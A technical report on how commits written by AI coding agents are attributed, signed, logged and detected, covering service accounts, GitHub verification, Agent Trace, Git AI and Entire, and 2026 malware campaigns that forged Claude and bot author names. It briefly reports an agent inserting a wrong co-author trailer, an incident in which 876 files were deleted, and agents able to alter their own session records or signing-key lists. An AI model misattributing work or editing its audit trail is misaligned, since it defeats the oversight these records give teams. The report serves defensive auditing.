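Ana is the merge request's author because GitLab, by default, stops authors from approving their own requests. If the service account were the author, Ana could ask for a change and then approve it alone. GitHub lists Copilot as the author, so it needs a special approval rule. GitHub documents that rule only for Copilot, so when another company's app opens the pull request, the person who asked for the work can presumably approve it.

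Composite identity doesn't cover everything GitLab's agents do. The chat agent in the editor and web interface doesn't use it. No human requests a scheduled run, so the service account is both author and committer, and only the account's own role limits what it can do. GitLab may also replace the committer with its own identity when it signs some commits made through its website or API.

### Shared accounts, agents that start agents, and edited branches

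An agent account often serves a whole company. If forty developers use Copilot, its commits all have the same author name, but the co-author line and the audit log can show whose task each commit came from.

The co-author line can be wrong, though. ypark reported in *Cloud Agent co-author hook can be preempted by AI-hallucinated Co-authored-by trailer* that Cursor's agent had copied a colleague's name from earlier commits. The colleague was the repository's most frequent agent user but hadn't started the run. Cursor uses a git hook to add the right person, but the hook stopped when it found an existing co-author line. Cursor confirmed the bug. Cursor also records each run's ID, owner, branch and where it started. This record should be a better source than the co-author line, but developers who aren't team administrators can look up only their own runs.

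Some connections omit the person from the commit. Notion warns that if a team links Cursor to its workspace app through a shared service account, commits name that account and not the member who started the run.

These records have no obvious place to note that one agent started another. GitHub's agent events have one session ID and one user, with no documented field for a parent session. GitLab raises an error if a second service account tries to authenticate the same request. On Ana's laptop, a second agent would normally inherit the same name settings and key, so its commits would look like the first agent's. Only the session logs could then link the two agents, if they record the handover.

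Human edits cause a different problem because they can get mixed with the agent's. If Ana corrects Copilot's work by pushing her own commit to its branch, the commit has her name, but a search for pull requests opened by Copilot will return her work too. If she amends Copilot's commit instead, git by default keeps Copilot as author and records her as committer, which puts her lines under the agent's name. Agent work can also end up in a person's pull request, because a comment beginning with `/devin` on Ana's pull request can make Devin take it over.

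A squash merge can remove the distinction between agent and human authorship. In *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*, Cursor's staff suggested squashing or amending commits to change the author.

### What a separate account allows after an incident

If an agent has its own account, a team can find its changes by searching for that account. When the programmer Simon Willison counted agents' pull requests on GitHub in 2025, he could find those from Copilot and Jules by account. For Claude Code and Codex, he had to search for phrases and labels, which people can delete.

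Agents' names in commits, when present, can also work well to identify agent commits. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, found 48,563 agent commits by searching for agents' names among authors and co-authors. They inspected 500 by hand and judged all of them correctly identified. They checked only commits the search had flagged, so they couldn't tell how many agent commits it had missed.

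A team can also cut off the agent without locking out a developer. GitHub lets administrators suspend or uninstall an app, which stops its access for everybody who shares the installation. This may not be enough if a user has also authorised the agent to act as them. Someone stopping a rogue Devin session, for instance, should check the user's linked account as well as the organisation's app. Cognition revokes the user's personal token when they unlink their account.

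None of this removes code. Stopping a Copilot session leaves the commits it has already pushed.

In GitLab, a service account's membership of a project shows only that the account could access it. GitLab's audit events for requests to its main API leave out git operations such as cloning, and GitLab deletes session records after a retention period. An investigator who finds no audit event or session record therefore can't conclude that the agent never touched the repository.

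### Seats, permissions and responsibility

A separate account costs money or takes time to set up. GitHub's terms, as quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, allow each person one free machine account. According to *What are GitHub Apps?*, an app doesn't use a GitHub licence, so it avoids the cost of a seat. GitLab offers service accounts on every plan, but composite identity only on paid plans.

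GitLab's *Agent Identity for the Duo Agent Platform* says that creating service accounts by hand requires maintainer-level access and doesn't scale as teams add agents. Existing security rules can also stop agents from working. GitLab's *Composite identity should work on projects where project members cannot be added* describes agents that failed because the project didn't allow new members. They opened a session, did nothing and eventually failed without an explanation.

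The new account may also have more access than the person using it. Devin works with the permissions the organisation granted, not those of the individual user. A developer might therefore be able to use Devin to change a repository she can't change herself, unless the company restricts her use of Devin. GitLab prevents this in runs where it checks both identities, but a team using scheduled runs has to restrict the service account itself.

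Crediting an agent can also hide who requested the work. GitHub's automatic release notes used to credit pull requests from Copilot cloud agent to `@copilot` alone. *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (GitHub, 2026) announced in June that the notes would also name the developer who requested the work. GitLab goes further and treats the person who prompted the agent as the author for compliance purposes, because it considers prompting an AI to write code equivalent to writing it. This gives an auditor someone to ask, but that person may never have read the code.

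## What a commit signature proves about an agent

Anyone can type an agent's name into a commit or a trailer. A cryptographic signature is harder to fake, because making one takes a private key. If only the agent can use a key, a signature made with it is strong evidence that the commit came from the agent. On an ordinary laptop, though, the agent and the developer can often use the same keys.

### How git signs a commit

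A signer has two matching keys. The private key makes signatures and has to stay secret, while the public key lets anybody check them. When Ana runs `git commit -S`, or has set git to sign every commit, git takes these steps:

1. It writes out the commit's text, from the tree line to the end of the message.
2. It hands the text to a signing program, which hashes it and signs the hash with Ana's private key.
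3. It adds the signature to the commit as an extra field.
4. It hashes the whole commit, signature included, to get the commit's ID.

In the discount fix, the new field would follow the committer line (the signature here is invented and shortened):

```
committer Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com> 1793610120 +0000
gpgsig -----BEGIN SSH SIGNATURE-----
 U1NIU0lHAAAAAQAAADMAAAALc3NoLWVkMjU1MTk...
 -----END SSH SIGNATURE-----

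Round the discount after tax
```

To check the signature, git removes that field and uses Ana's public key to verify the signature against the remaining text. The tree ID depends on every file in the snapshot and the parent ID on all the earlier history, so changing any file or earlier commit makes the check fail. The signature also covers the trailers, so deleting a co-author line makes the check fail too, whether or not the line is true.

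Developers mostly sign with GPG, an encryption program, or with SSH keys, which many already use to push commits. SSH is simpler to set up, but GPG keys can expire and their owners can revoke them. Larger organisations sometimes issue S/MIME certificates instead.

A newer method avoids long-lived keys. The signing program creates a temporary key, the person or automated job proves its identity to a certificate authority, and the authority issues a certificate that links the key to that identity for a few minutes. This leaves no permanent key to steal, but an agent that can use Ana's login could still get a certificate in her name.

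### What GitHub checks before it shows "Verified"

GitHub checks a GPG or SSH signature against the public keys on the account that the committer's email address belongs to. For S/MIME, it checks the certificate against a standard list of trusted authorities, according to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*. If the certificate comes from an authority outside that list, verification fails even if the signature is valid.

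If the check succeeds, GitHub labels the commit "Verified". The label means that someone or something with access to the private key signed exactly this commit, or that GitHub signed it. It doesn't show that a person was present or that the code is safe.

A "Verified" label on GitHub doesn't mean that the author line is true. If Ana signs with her own key but sets the author to Claude, GitHub still shows "Verified" by default. An account owner can change this by turning on vigilant mode. A commit that names the owner as author but has someone else's valid signature is then labeled "Partially verified", and an unsigned commit in the owner's name is labeled "Unverified" instead of having no label. Cupprum's *Signing commits* shows a commit made under the false name Robert, which GitHub displayed with an "Unverified" label.

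GitHub does not verify co-author lines separately. On one signed commit that credited the update bot Dependabot as co-author, it displayed the notice "We cannot verify signatures from co-authors". For a co-author line that names an AI tool, a "Verified" label therefore shows only that the line was there when somebody signed the commit.

GitHub checks a signature when the commit arrives and keeps the result permanently, even if the owner later revokes the key. So if a thief signs commits with Ana's key on Monday and she revokes it on Tuesday, Monday's commits stay "Verified". The stored result also has a timestamp that the committer can't set, which helps reveal backdated commits if they are signed.

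### An agent with the developer's key

If Ana sets git to sign automatically, an agent running in her terminal will normally sign as her. A background program usually keeps her key unlocked after she types the passphrase once, so the agent can sign without the passphrase. GitHub lets her use one SSH key for both pushing and signing. It will show "Verified" beside Ana's name whether she or the agent made the commit.

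Here signing makes attribution slightly worse, since a colleague may take the label as evidence that Ana made the commit in person. A hardware key that needs a touch for every signature would at least show that somebody was at the machine, though that person might have approved the signature without reading the change.

### An agent with its own key

A team can instead create a key for the agent and register it on the agent's own account. A valid signature from that key then points to the agent, whatever name is in the author line.

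The strength of that evidence depends on where the key is kept. If the agent runs on Ana's laptop under her login, Ana can sign with the agent's key, and the agent can probably sign with hers. Running the agent on a separate machine, with no access to developers' keys, solves most of the problem, although whoever administers that machine could still use the agent's key.

Ana could also add the agent's key to her own GitHub account, which accepts any number of signing keys. GitHub would then show "Verified" beside her name on commits signed with either key, but the team could still tell the keys apart on its own computers. As somelamecode explains, git can check SSH signatures against an allowed-signers file, which maps email addresses to public keys. The team needs such a file anyway to check signatures without relying on GitHub.

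### Commits that GitHub signs

GitHub uses its own key to sign commits that people make on its website. GitHub's *A simpler API for authoring commits* (2021) describes a request, `createCommitOnBranch`, that extends this to programs. The program sends the file changes, and GitHub creates and signs the commit.

Agents can get a "Verified" label this way without a signing key. Pigweed, a project that makes software for small devices, turns on a signing option in its automated Claude workflow so that the bot's commits show as "Verified". The *commit-headless* tool, listed on pkg.go.dev, recreates existing local commits through GitHub, which signs them. GitHub's signature therefore doesn't show where the code was written or what wrote it.

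`createCommitOnBranch` makes the author line more reliable. According to GitHub's reference documentation, it doesn't let the caller choose an author and never will. The author is always the owner of the credential used for the request, so a commit an agent makes with Ana's token lists Ana as the author, and one it makes with an app's token lists the app.

GitHub also has an older interface that lets callers set any author and committer. For bots, GitHub verifies commits only when the request contains no custom author, committer or signature details. A commit that a bot makes through GitHub can therefore have a false author or GitHub's signature, but apparently not both.

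Copilot cloud agent has the simplest arrangement, because GitHub both runs the agent and verifies its signatures. The agent has signed every commit since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). Before that, neither genuine nor forged Copilot commits had a "Verified" label, and repositories that required signatures couldn't use the agent. The signature also protects the session log link that GitHub puts in each of the agent's commit messages.

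### Malware under automation's names

In 2026 several malware campaigns used stolen credentials or throwaway accounts to push commits disguised as routine automation. The Hacker News' *Megalodon GitHub Attack Targets 5,561 Repos with Malicious CI/CD Workflows* (2026) reported 5,718 malicious commits within six hours in May, made under invented names such as `build-bot` and `ci-bot`. That month an attacker targeting TanStack, a family of web development libraries, used the author address `claude@users.noreply.github.com`, according to ThreatLocker. Claude Code's actual trailer has an address at anthropic.com.

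The IronWorm malware used the same false Claude address. JFrog's *IronWorm* (2026) counted 57 backdated malicious commits. Each copied the date of the repository's last genuine commit, so one appeared to be about 13 years old, long before Claude existed. GitHub's activity log showed that the commits had all been pushed within the previous few days by `ocrybit`, the account of a developer whose credentials the malware had stolen. JFrog doesn't report whether the commits were signed. GitHub almost certainly didn't sign them, since its signing request wouldn't have accepted a false author.

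Miasma, a related worm, imitated a different bot, GitHub's own `github-actions` automation. On 3 June 2026, it added the same commit to five of the developer Ionut-Cristian Florescu's repositories within 49 seconds, with `github-actions` as the author. Florescu looked up one of the commits, and GitHub returned `"verified": false, "reason": "unsigned"` (*The Bot That Never Was*, 2026). He concluded that someone had forged the author and sent the commit with an ordinary `git push`.

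Florescu was right about the forgery but wrong about the push. In *Miasma worm, Part 2*, he reported that GitHub's logs showed only API requests, made with a token he had created in January. He had since reinstalled both his laptops, but that didn't cancel the token. The worm had evidently used a method that accepts any author and leaves the commit unsigned.

The malicious commits more often carried a real maintainer's name than the bot's. Florescu later found a second set on side branches, under his own name and with false dates as early as 2023. In a wider scan, SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* catalogued 808 of the worm's commits, and all but three had a real maintainer's name. A team that looked only for suspicious bots would have missed nearly all of them. Florescu and SafeDep both recommend searching every branch for the malicious file instead.

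deepspecter, in *Riding the Sandworm*, measured 1,311 Miasma commits and found that 93% were unsigned and 75% backdated. It counted only 58% as having a false author, which seems to conflict with SafeDep's result. But deepspecter compared the author with the account that pushed, so a commit in Florescu's name sent with Florescu's stolen token would count as genuine.

deepspecter recommends treating a missing signature as a warning sign when the real maintainer normally signs. Florescu didn't normally sign, so the forged commits under his name looked like his usual work. Plenty of honest commits have no signature either, for reasons as ordinary as never having set up a key, as ramimac.me points out.

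### The disputed "claude" commits of August 2026

On 4 August 2026 another worm, ChainDrop, spread through packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, starting from the account of the developer who maintains the storage library keyv. *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the worm's commits named Claude as author and showed as "Verified". If so, requiring signatures would do little to prevent forged agent names.

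Aguirre inferred this from the malware's code, where the false Claude address appears next to the `createCommitOnBranch` request. GitHub signs commits made that way but doesn't let the caller choose the author, so the address could be in the code without ever appearing on a signed commit.

The commits that researchers recovered fit GitHub's rule. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) records five commits signed by GitHub that appeared within four seconds, all with `github-actions[bot]` as author. The commits that added the malware to the packages were unsigned. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) and Cycode's *No install required* (2026) both list `claude` as the author name on the worm's commits, but neither reports a "Verified" label on them. The false Claude commits were probably unsigned and the signed ones probably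 named the bot, although no report classifies all the worm's commits by author and signature.

The five signed commits are a harder problem than a forged name because they were malicious but came from the real bot identity, with a real signature. Datadog found that the worm could use credentials available inside GitHub's automated workflows, which would explain why the bot was listed as the author. If so, GitHub identified the credential correctly, but the worm was using it.

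Cycode warns that the false Claude name could also mislead investigators. If they sorted the commits by author, they would suspect an AI agent and overlook the hijacked human account. For a team that uses Claude Code, the malicious commits would appear among the agent's normal work.

### A signing policy that makes agent commits searchable

A team can't trust a search for its agents' commits until it gives each agent a key that people don't use and keeps people's keys away from the agents. Without that separation, the other rules don't help much.

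The team should also require signatures on every branch that agents work on or that it deploys from. GitHub can block commits that aren't signed and verified, and Florescu turned this on after the attack. The rule would have rejected Miasma's commits in the form the worm made them. Florescu notes that the malware also contained code for the signed request, so it might have got through by using that instead. Its commits would then have had to name the owner of the stolen token, which would at least have identified the right account.

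The search itself should go by key. With the agent's public key in the allowed-signers file, this command lists its commits (the start of the key's fingerprint is invented):

```
git log --all --format='%G? %GF %h %an: %s' | grep '^G SHA256:k3XvQ9'
```

`%G?` prints `G` for a good signature, and `%GF` prints the fingerprint of the key that made it. The command doesn't use the author line, so a commit forged under the name "claude" won't appear in the output, but a commit the agent made under Ana's name will. Agents shouldn't be able to edit the allowed-signers file, because they might add another key under Ana's address.

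When GitHub signs a commit, it uses its own key for both people and agents, so the team has to search for agents' commits by author and compare the results with GitHub's audit log. The team also has to choose its merge method carefully, because GitHub's "rebase and merge" creates new commits without the original signatures.

Under these rules, a commit in the results very probably came from the agent's machine. The search can still miss agent work. If Ana lets an agent edit files and then commits them herself, the commit has her signature and nothing in it shows that the agent wrote the code.

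## Session logs and line-by-line records

A signature can show that a commit came from an agent's machine, but not what Ana asked for, what else the agent did that morning, or which of the twelve lines it wrote. Those details are in the session log, the stored record of the agent's run. To use it, a team has to be able to trace a suspicious line of code to the right log, and the log has to still exist.

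### What a log adds to the commit

Suppose Ana's session included some steps that she never mentioned to Ben:

| In the session | In the commit |
|---|---|
| Ana asks the agent to fix the rounding of discounts | Only the agent's summary, "Round the discount after tax" |
| The agent edits the tax module, sees the tests fail and undoes the edit | Nothing |
| The agent runs a script that recalculates prices in a shared test database | Nothing |
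| The agent changes twelve lines and the tests pass | The twelve lines as they stood after Ana's corrections |

If prices in the test database later look wrong, the log may be the only record that connects them to the agent. Transcripts also made it possible to trace a deletion of 876 files, which this report covers later.

According to GitHub, logs for Copilot cloud agent include the model's reasoning and the tools it used. The list of tool calls is better evidence than the reasoning, which is only the model's own account. The log matters more for hosted agents because nobody can inspect the agent's temporary machine after the session ends, when GitHub destroys it.

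A log also has gaps, because it covers only what passed through the agent. Ana made her two corrections in her own editor, so from the log alone it would seem that the agent wrote all twelve lines. The team would have to compare the log with the commit to find the ten that were committed unchanged. When an agent runs a script, the log normally shows the command and its output, which may not list every file the script changed.

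### From a Copilot commit to its log

In March 2026 GitHub began adding the `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer to every commit by Copilot cloud agent. The trailer holds a web link to the session behind the commit. This command lists the links:

```
git log --all --format='%h %(trailers:key=Agent-Logs-Url,valueonly)'
```

A developer can open the link in a browser, or read the log in a terminal by running `gh agent-task view --log` in GitHub's command-line tool with the repository and pull request number.

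GitHub calls this a permanent link, but the repository contains only the link. The log is on GitHub's servers, so someone with a clone but no access to the repository on GitHub can't read it. Everyone with access can see cloud sessions by default. Users can archive these sessions but not delete them, which makes them better evidence than most logs.

It is less clear how long GitHub keeps the session logs. *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls*, by the Microsoft employee jorgebalderas (2025), gave the period as "the life of the account" for Business and Enterprise customers. If that still holds, a company that closes its GitHub account and moves its code elsewhere would keep the trailers but lose the logs. The main branch can also lose the trailer if whoever squash-merges the pull request leaves it out of the new commit message.

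By default, GitHub syncs Copilot command-line sessions from a developer's own machine to the developer's account, but they are private until the developer shares them. Ben therefore can't open Ana's local session without her help. Developers can also delete their local sessions, and VS Code's *Sync Copilot sessions to GitHub* has an option to remove a session permanently from both the laptop and the cloud.

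Even a surviving local record may be incomplete. According to VS Code's *Query session history with chronicle*, the editor's searchable history keeps up to 1,000 characters of each user message and 5,000 of each response, so it would cut off the end of a long instruction. A developer who wants the whole conversation can export it as a separate file.

Since July 2026, enterprises that manage their employees' GitHub accounts centrally have had a way around this. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a feed of prompts, responses and tool calls from all of Copilot's versions, which a company can send to its own logging system. Companies can also request the data on demand, but only for the last 48 hours. A team that deploys on Friday afternoon and discovers the damage on Monday morning would have the data only if it had already set up the feed.

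### The Agent Trace format

A link from a commit to a log doesn't show which lines the agent wrote. Cursor published a draft format for that in January 2026. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), at version 0.1.0, defines a trace record, a small file that assigns ranges of lines to people or AI models. For Ana's fix it might look like this (the IDs and hashes are invented):

```
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "7d0c1b52-3c5e-4f0e-9a57-2b8f6c1e4d90",
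  "timestamp": "2026-11-02T09:02:00Z",
  "vcs": {
    "type": "git",
    "revision": "b7e41d09c2f6835ab1907de4c6f2a3580d9e17c4"
  },
  "files": [{
    "path": "src/discount.ts",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "file:///home/ana/sessions/481.jsonl",
      "contributor": {
        "type": "ai",
        "model_id": "anthropic/claude-opus-5-5"
      },
      "ranges": [
        { "start_line": 40, "end_line": 44,
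          "content_hash": "murmur3:5c20e9f1" },
        { "start_line": 45, "end_line": 46,
          "contributor": { "type": "mixed" } },
        { "start_line": 47, "end_line": 51,
          "content_hash": "murmur3:e83a07bd" }
      ]
    }]
  }]
}
```

`revision` is the commit ID. Under each file, the record groups lines by the conversation with the agent that produced them, and `url` gives the location of that conversation. Here, `url` points to a file on Ana's laptop, which her colleagues can't open.

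The contributor type applies to the whole conversation unless a range overrides it, as lines 45 and 46 do. There are four types:

- `human`: a person wrote the code directly.
- `ai`: a model generated it.
- `mixed`: a person edited a model's output, or a model edited a person's code.
- `unknown`: nobody can determine the origin.

The draft sets no threshold for `mixed`, so a line in which Ana changed one character could get the same label as a line she almost completely rewrote.

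Most of the useful fields are optional, including the commit, the model and the link to the conversation. A valid record needs only a version, an ID, a time and a list of files. There is no standard field for the person who asked for the work, although a tool could put that in the free-form `metadata` field. The draft's schema accepts only two-part version numbers such as `1.0`, so the draft's own examples, which use `0.1.0`, would fail validation.

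### Looking up one line

Suppose that a month later Ben suspects line 67 of `src/discount.ts`. Somebody has since added twenty lines near the top of the file, so this is the line that was number 47 in Ana's commit. Agent Trace relies on `git blame`, which finds the commit that last changed each line:

```
git blame --porcelain -L 67,67 src/discount.ts
```

The first line of the output would be:

```
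b7e41d09c2f6835ab1907de4c6f2a3580d9e17c4 47 67 1
```

This gives the commit's ID, the line's number in that commit, its current number, and the number of lines in the group. Ben finds the trace record whose revision matches the commit ID, then finds the file in that record and the range that includes line 47. The record lists the agent as the contributor for that range, which covers lines 47 to 51.

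Ben has to search the record for the line's old number, which is its position in the recorded commit. The draft makes clear elsewhere that ranges refer to these positions, but its instructions call the line N throughout. Someone who took that literally would search for line 67 and find nothing, or the wrong author.

Blame can also lead to the wrong commit. If a colleague moves the function to another file, blame normally shows the commit that moved it. The content hash, a short value computed from the text of a range, helps in this case because a tool can hash the moved lines and look for the same value in older records. This works only if nobody edited the lines during the move, since changing one character produces a different hash.

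Deleted lines are a bigger gap for incident work. The draft counts deletions as contributions, but its ranges can only point to lines that exist. If the agent broke the checkout page by removing a check, Ben would have to search the history for the commit that removed it, for example with `git log -S`, and then find the session that produced that commit.

Rebases and squash merges replace commits with new ones, whose IDs don't match any existing record. Cursor leaves the solution to tool makers and expects their experience to shape later versions of its draft. The draft also supports Jujutsu, a newer version control system that, unlike Git, gives each change an ID that stays the same through such rewriting.

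### Four places to keep the records

Agent Trace doesn't specify where to store its records. They can't be files in the commit they describe, because a commit's ID depends on all its files and the record has to contain that ID. The tools have settled on four kinds of store:

| Store | Example | Who can read it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's server | Copilot cloud agent's logs | People with access to the repository on GitHub | The vendor controls access and retention |
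| Local files | Claude Code's session files | Whoever can use the laptop | The developer or the agent can change or delete them |
| Git notes | Git AI's line records | Anyone who fetches the notes | They belong to one commit ID, so rewriting the commit separates them |
| A separate branch | Entire's transcripts | Anyone who can read the repository | Private material spreads with the code |

A git note is text that git attaches to an existing commit without changing it. This makes notes convenient for attribution, since a tool can add the record after the commit has its ID. But a normal clone or push leaves notes out. con/serve's *Git AI* points out that a repository needs extra configuration to send them.

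### Git AI's line records in git notes

Git AI is an open-source tool that began as one developer's attempt to find out how much of his code AI had written. It doesn't try to recognise AI code by its style. Instead, it has the agent report its edits, in these steps:

1. Just before the agent edits a file, Git AI takes a checkpoint and attributes any changes since the last one to a human.
2. The agent makes its edit.
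3. Git AI takes another checkpoint and attributes the new changes to the agent.
4. When someone commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a note that lists which session wrote which lines.

After Ana's commit, `git log --show-notes=ai` would show something like this, followed by details of the session:

```
Notes (ai):
    src/discount.ts
      session_1 40-44,47-51
```

Ana's two lines are absent because the checkpoint taken at her commit attributed them to her. Git AI's blame command works much like Ben's lookup. It runs `git blame`, takes each line's original number, and checks it against the note on the original commit.

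Git AI addresses the problem that Agent Trace leaves open. When Ana rebases or squashes her branch, Git AI finds where the agent's lines ended up and writes new notes for the new commits, usually within a tenth of a second. Its documentation lists some operations it can't follow, including `git mv`, which renames files. A squash merge on GitHub's website runs on GitHub's servers, where Ana's copy of Git AI isn't running, so a team needs an automated job to transfer the notes to the new commit.

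Shell commands also make attribution difficult, because an agent can use them to write a file without its editing tool. Agent Trace suggests comparing the files before and after a script runs. Git AI attributes such files and can link a generated database migration to the exact command that created it. It also records which session started a subagent, an agent launched by another agent.

Git AI's notes link to conversation transcripts stored outside git, either on the developer's machine, in Git AI's cloud service or on a company's own server. This keeps the notes small, but a colleague who has the line ranges may not be able to read the session.

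### Entire's transcripts on a separate branch

Entire takes the opposite approach and puts the whole transcript in the repository. When Ana or her agent commits, Entire stores the session on a branch called `entire/checkpoints/v1` and adds a trailer to the commit message, as in this example from Entire's *Checkpoints*:

```
Entire-Checkpoint: a3b2c4d5e6f7
```

The next ordinary push uploads the branch too. Ben can then pass the commit's ID to `entire checkpoint explain` and read the prompts and responses without Ana's help. Developers can also undo an agent's work by going back to a stored checkpoint.

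The trailer identifies a session, not individual lines. Entire's experimental command `entire why` traces a line to the prompt that produced it. con/serve suggests using Git AI for line-level attribution and a tool such as Entire to record the reasoning, which seems sensible if a team is willing to maintain both.

### Secrets, privacy and size

A transcript can contain much more sensitive material than the code. An agent that prints a configuration file while debugging copies any password in the file into the log. Ana might also paste a customer's complaint, including the customer's name and address, into her request.

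Entire removes the passwords and keys it detects before it writes to its branch, but describes this as "best-effort". Its temporary branches may contain unredacted text, so developers shouldn't push them. If the repository is public, the transcripts are too, and any secret Entire misses is as hard to withdraw as one committed in the code.

A project can send the transcripts to a separate private repository instead. The setting for this is normally in a shared file, so everyone who forks the project inherits it. To avoid uploading a contributor's sessions to somebody else's repository, Entire ignores the setting when it appears to be inherited and saves the transcripts to the contributor's own repository. The main project may then merge a commit whose trailer points to a transcript the project doesn't have.

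Stricter privacy can hinder an investigation. In Git AI's team service, only the person who created a private session can read the raw transcript. If Ana is on holiday when the checkout page breaks, Ben may know that line 47 came from session 1 but not be able to see what she asked for. A company that wants to use these logs after incidents should decide beforehand who may open them and under what conditions.

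Transcripts also take up space. A normal clone downloads every branch, so developers who never read Entire's transcripts get them anyway if they are in the main repository. Notes can also grow too large. The tool whogitit, which also stores attribution in notes, warns when a note exceeds 512 KB and rejects any above 4 MB.

### Missing and altered records

Git AI depends on each agent reporting its edits in a format it can read, so changes to an agent can break tracking. Git AI's *Changelog* describes three cases. Copilot's command-line version renamed its tools, the Codex desktop app began using longer names, and Cursor added a new editing tool. Each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI's developers updated Git AI.

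A missed edit may be recorded as human work instead of leaving a visible gap. Under the checkpoint rule, Git AI attributes unreported changes to a human the next time an agent starts to edit. If Ana's agent writes fifty lines that Git AI misses, the note could credit all fifty to her. Agent Trace has an `unknown` label for code of uncertain origin, but a tool can only use that label if it detects that something is missing.

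Notes can also get lost after a tool has written them correctly. In repositories that receive about a thousand commits an hour, developers' uploads of notes collided and some never arrived. Git AI now offers a separate server for very large repositories. After some teams lost attribution under heavy load, its developers also rewrote the code that tracks attribution through rebases and squashes.

When a commit has no note, Git AI can match its author against the names and email addresses of known hosted agents and show the corresponding tool in its blame output. This helps with agents that run where Git AI isn't installed, but a forged author line like the ChainDrop worm's could produce a false match. An investigator should check whether a result comes from a note before relying on it.

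Someone can also change a record deliberately. Notes are stored outside the commit, so the commit's signature doesn't cover them. Anyone with permission to push notes can rewrite them. An agent running under Ana's login can edit session files in her home directory. Agent Trace has no signature field, and its examples use MurmurHash3, a hash function designed for speed, not security. A forger could easily compute a new hash to match altered text.

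The vendor's server is the safest of the four stores in this respect, since neither Ana nor her agent can rewrite Copilot's cloud logs. Promptly streaming sessions to a company server that agents can't write to gives similar protection. Stronger evidence may come from TRACE, a standard that uses hardware to attest to what an AI system ran. The Linux Foundation took it on in August 2026, and AMD, Intel and Microsoft support it. TRACE is separate from Agent Trace, despite the similar name.

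### Adoption and accuracy by late 2026

Agent Trace was still a 0.1.0 draft in late November 2026. con/serve lists Cognition, Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among its backers, though backers don't necessarily produce records in the format. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reported "early signals of adoption" in April, with support from the coding agents Cline and OpenCode. It advised teams to assess the format, which is weaker than recommending it.

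Thoughtworks also counted Git AI as an implementation of Agent Trace. However, Git AI's documentation describes its own format for notes, which is laid out differently from an Agent Trace record, so a tool built for one may not be able to read the other.

Git AI has a more visible following, with about 2,900 stars on GitHub, and its developers say they have helped companies with thousands of developers install it. In September 2026, OpenAI hired its founders to help measure what Codex contributes, according to Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), which summarised a report by The New Stack. Git AI's website now describes it as part of OpenAI. Git AI also tracks agents made by several of OpenAI's competitors, which may become less willing to help it do so. The notes already in repositories would stay readable even if those companies stopped helping.

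Copilot's log links probably reach more commits than either project, because GitHub adds them without anyone installing anything. They cover only the cloud agent.

There is much less evidence on accuracy. Git AI's developers describe its attribution as accurate, but its documentation and changelog give no error rate. Thoughtworks' *Git AI* (2026) judges the checkpoint method more accurate than counting lines as an agent inserts them, but gives no measurement. Git AI's developers run an automated test of whether attribution survives random sequences of rebases, squashes and similar operations, but it wouldn't catch an agent that had stopped reporting its edits.

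A team could measure how accurate the notes are by having a person and an agent edit the same files while a separate recorder tracks who wrote each line. The team would then squash and merge the work as usual and compare the notes with the recording. The comparison would give precision, the share of lines credited to the agent that it wrote, and recall, the share of the agent's lines that the notes credit to it. The team should repeat the test whenever it updates an agent, because Git AI's records have gone missing after such updates.

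## How much agent work is marked, and whether the rest can be detected

Few repositories have line-by-line records, so researchers usually measure agents' work by counting marked commits, which have an explicit sign of an agent, such as a trailer or an agent's name in the author field. These counts now run into the millions, but we can't calculate from them what share of agents' commits is marked, because nobody knows how many are unmarked.

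### Four kinds of trace in 180 million repositories

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched for traces of AI coding agents in World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million git repositories from GitHub, GitLab and other hosts. They used snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026, and removed forks so that copies wouldn't inflate the totals. They sorted the traces into four types and checked 495 matches by hand.

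| Type | Trace | Example | Confirmed by hand, October 2025 | Confirmed by hand, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's own account is the author | OpenHands | 100% | 100% |
| B | Text in the commit message | "Generated by Replit", Claude's co-author trailer | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| C | A tag added to the developer's name | `(aider)` | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| D | A configuration file, with few or no marked commits | `copilot-instructions.md` | Not checked | 92.0% |

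The figure for configuration files measures only whether the file was genuine, not whether anybody used the agent. The low October figure for message text comes partly from a faulty pattern for Replit, an app-building service, which matched four commits, only one of them correctly. Without Replit, the figure is still only 77.6%. Some of the wrong matches on names were people called Claude.

Khosravani and Mockus identified 850,157 Claude Code commits in the October 2025 snapshot. Searching the author field for Anthropic's address found only 28,154 of them (3.3%). The same search found 4.0% in the April 2026 snapshot. These shares are low because Claude Code, by default, leaves the developer as author and puts Claude in a trailer. A study that looked only at author accounts would therefore have missed nearly all of the identified commits.

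This gap comes from the search method, and a better search closes it. Of the 28,154 commits with Anthropic's address in the author field, 21,971 also had a Claude signature in the message. Searching messages alone would have found about 99% of the total.

Marked commits have also become much more common. Khosravani and Mockus found that, in projects with at least one marked commit, the marked share grew from 1.6% of commits in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, excluding conventional bots. Hora and Robbes found that about 4% of commits in 2025 were marked in repositories with agent configuration files. In the older, busy repositories that Horikawa and colleagues studied, marked Claude Code commits alone rose from 0.3% of the commits tested in mid-2025 to 10.8% in August 2026. These samples differ too much to give a single trend, and part of any rise could come from developers marking a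 larger share of their agents' work.

### Why the total is a lower bound

The 850,157 commits are only those that matched a search pattern. If a developer switches off the trailer, or lets the agent edit files and then commits them herself, the commit does not match. Squash merges can also drop marks from the original commits.

Searching for marked commits can greatly undercount agent work. AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by coding agents, contains 814,522 from OpenAI's Codex, yet Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits. They blame squash merges for erasing the attribution. Their search pattern probably contributed, since it matched "Generated by Codex" and "codex-cli" and would have missed a co-author line with OpenAI's address. They also found no commits by Cursor, but they searched for a name suffix that Cursor doesn't seem to use. Horikawa and colleagues later found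 1,160 in 27 repositories by searching for the account `cursoragent`.

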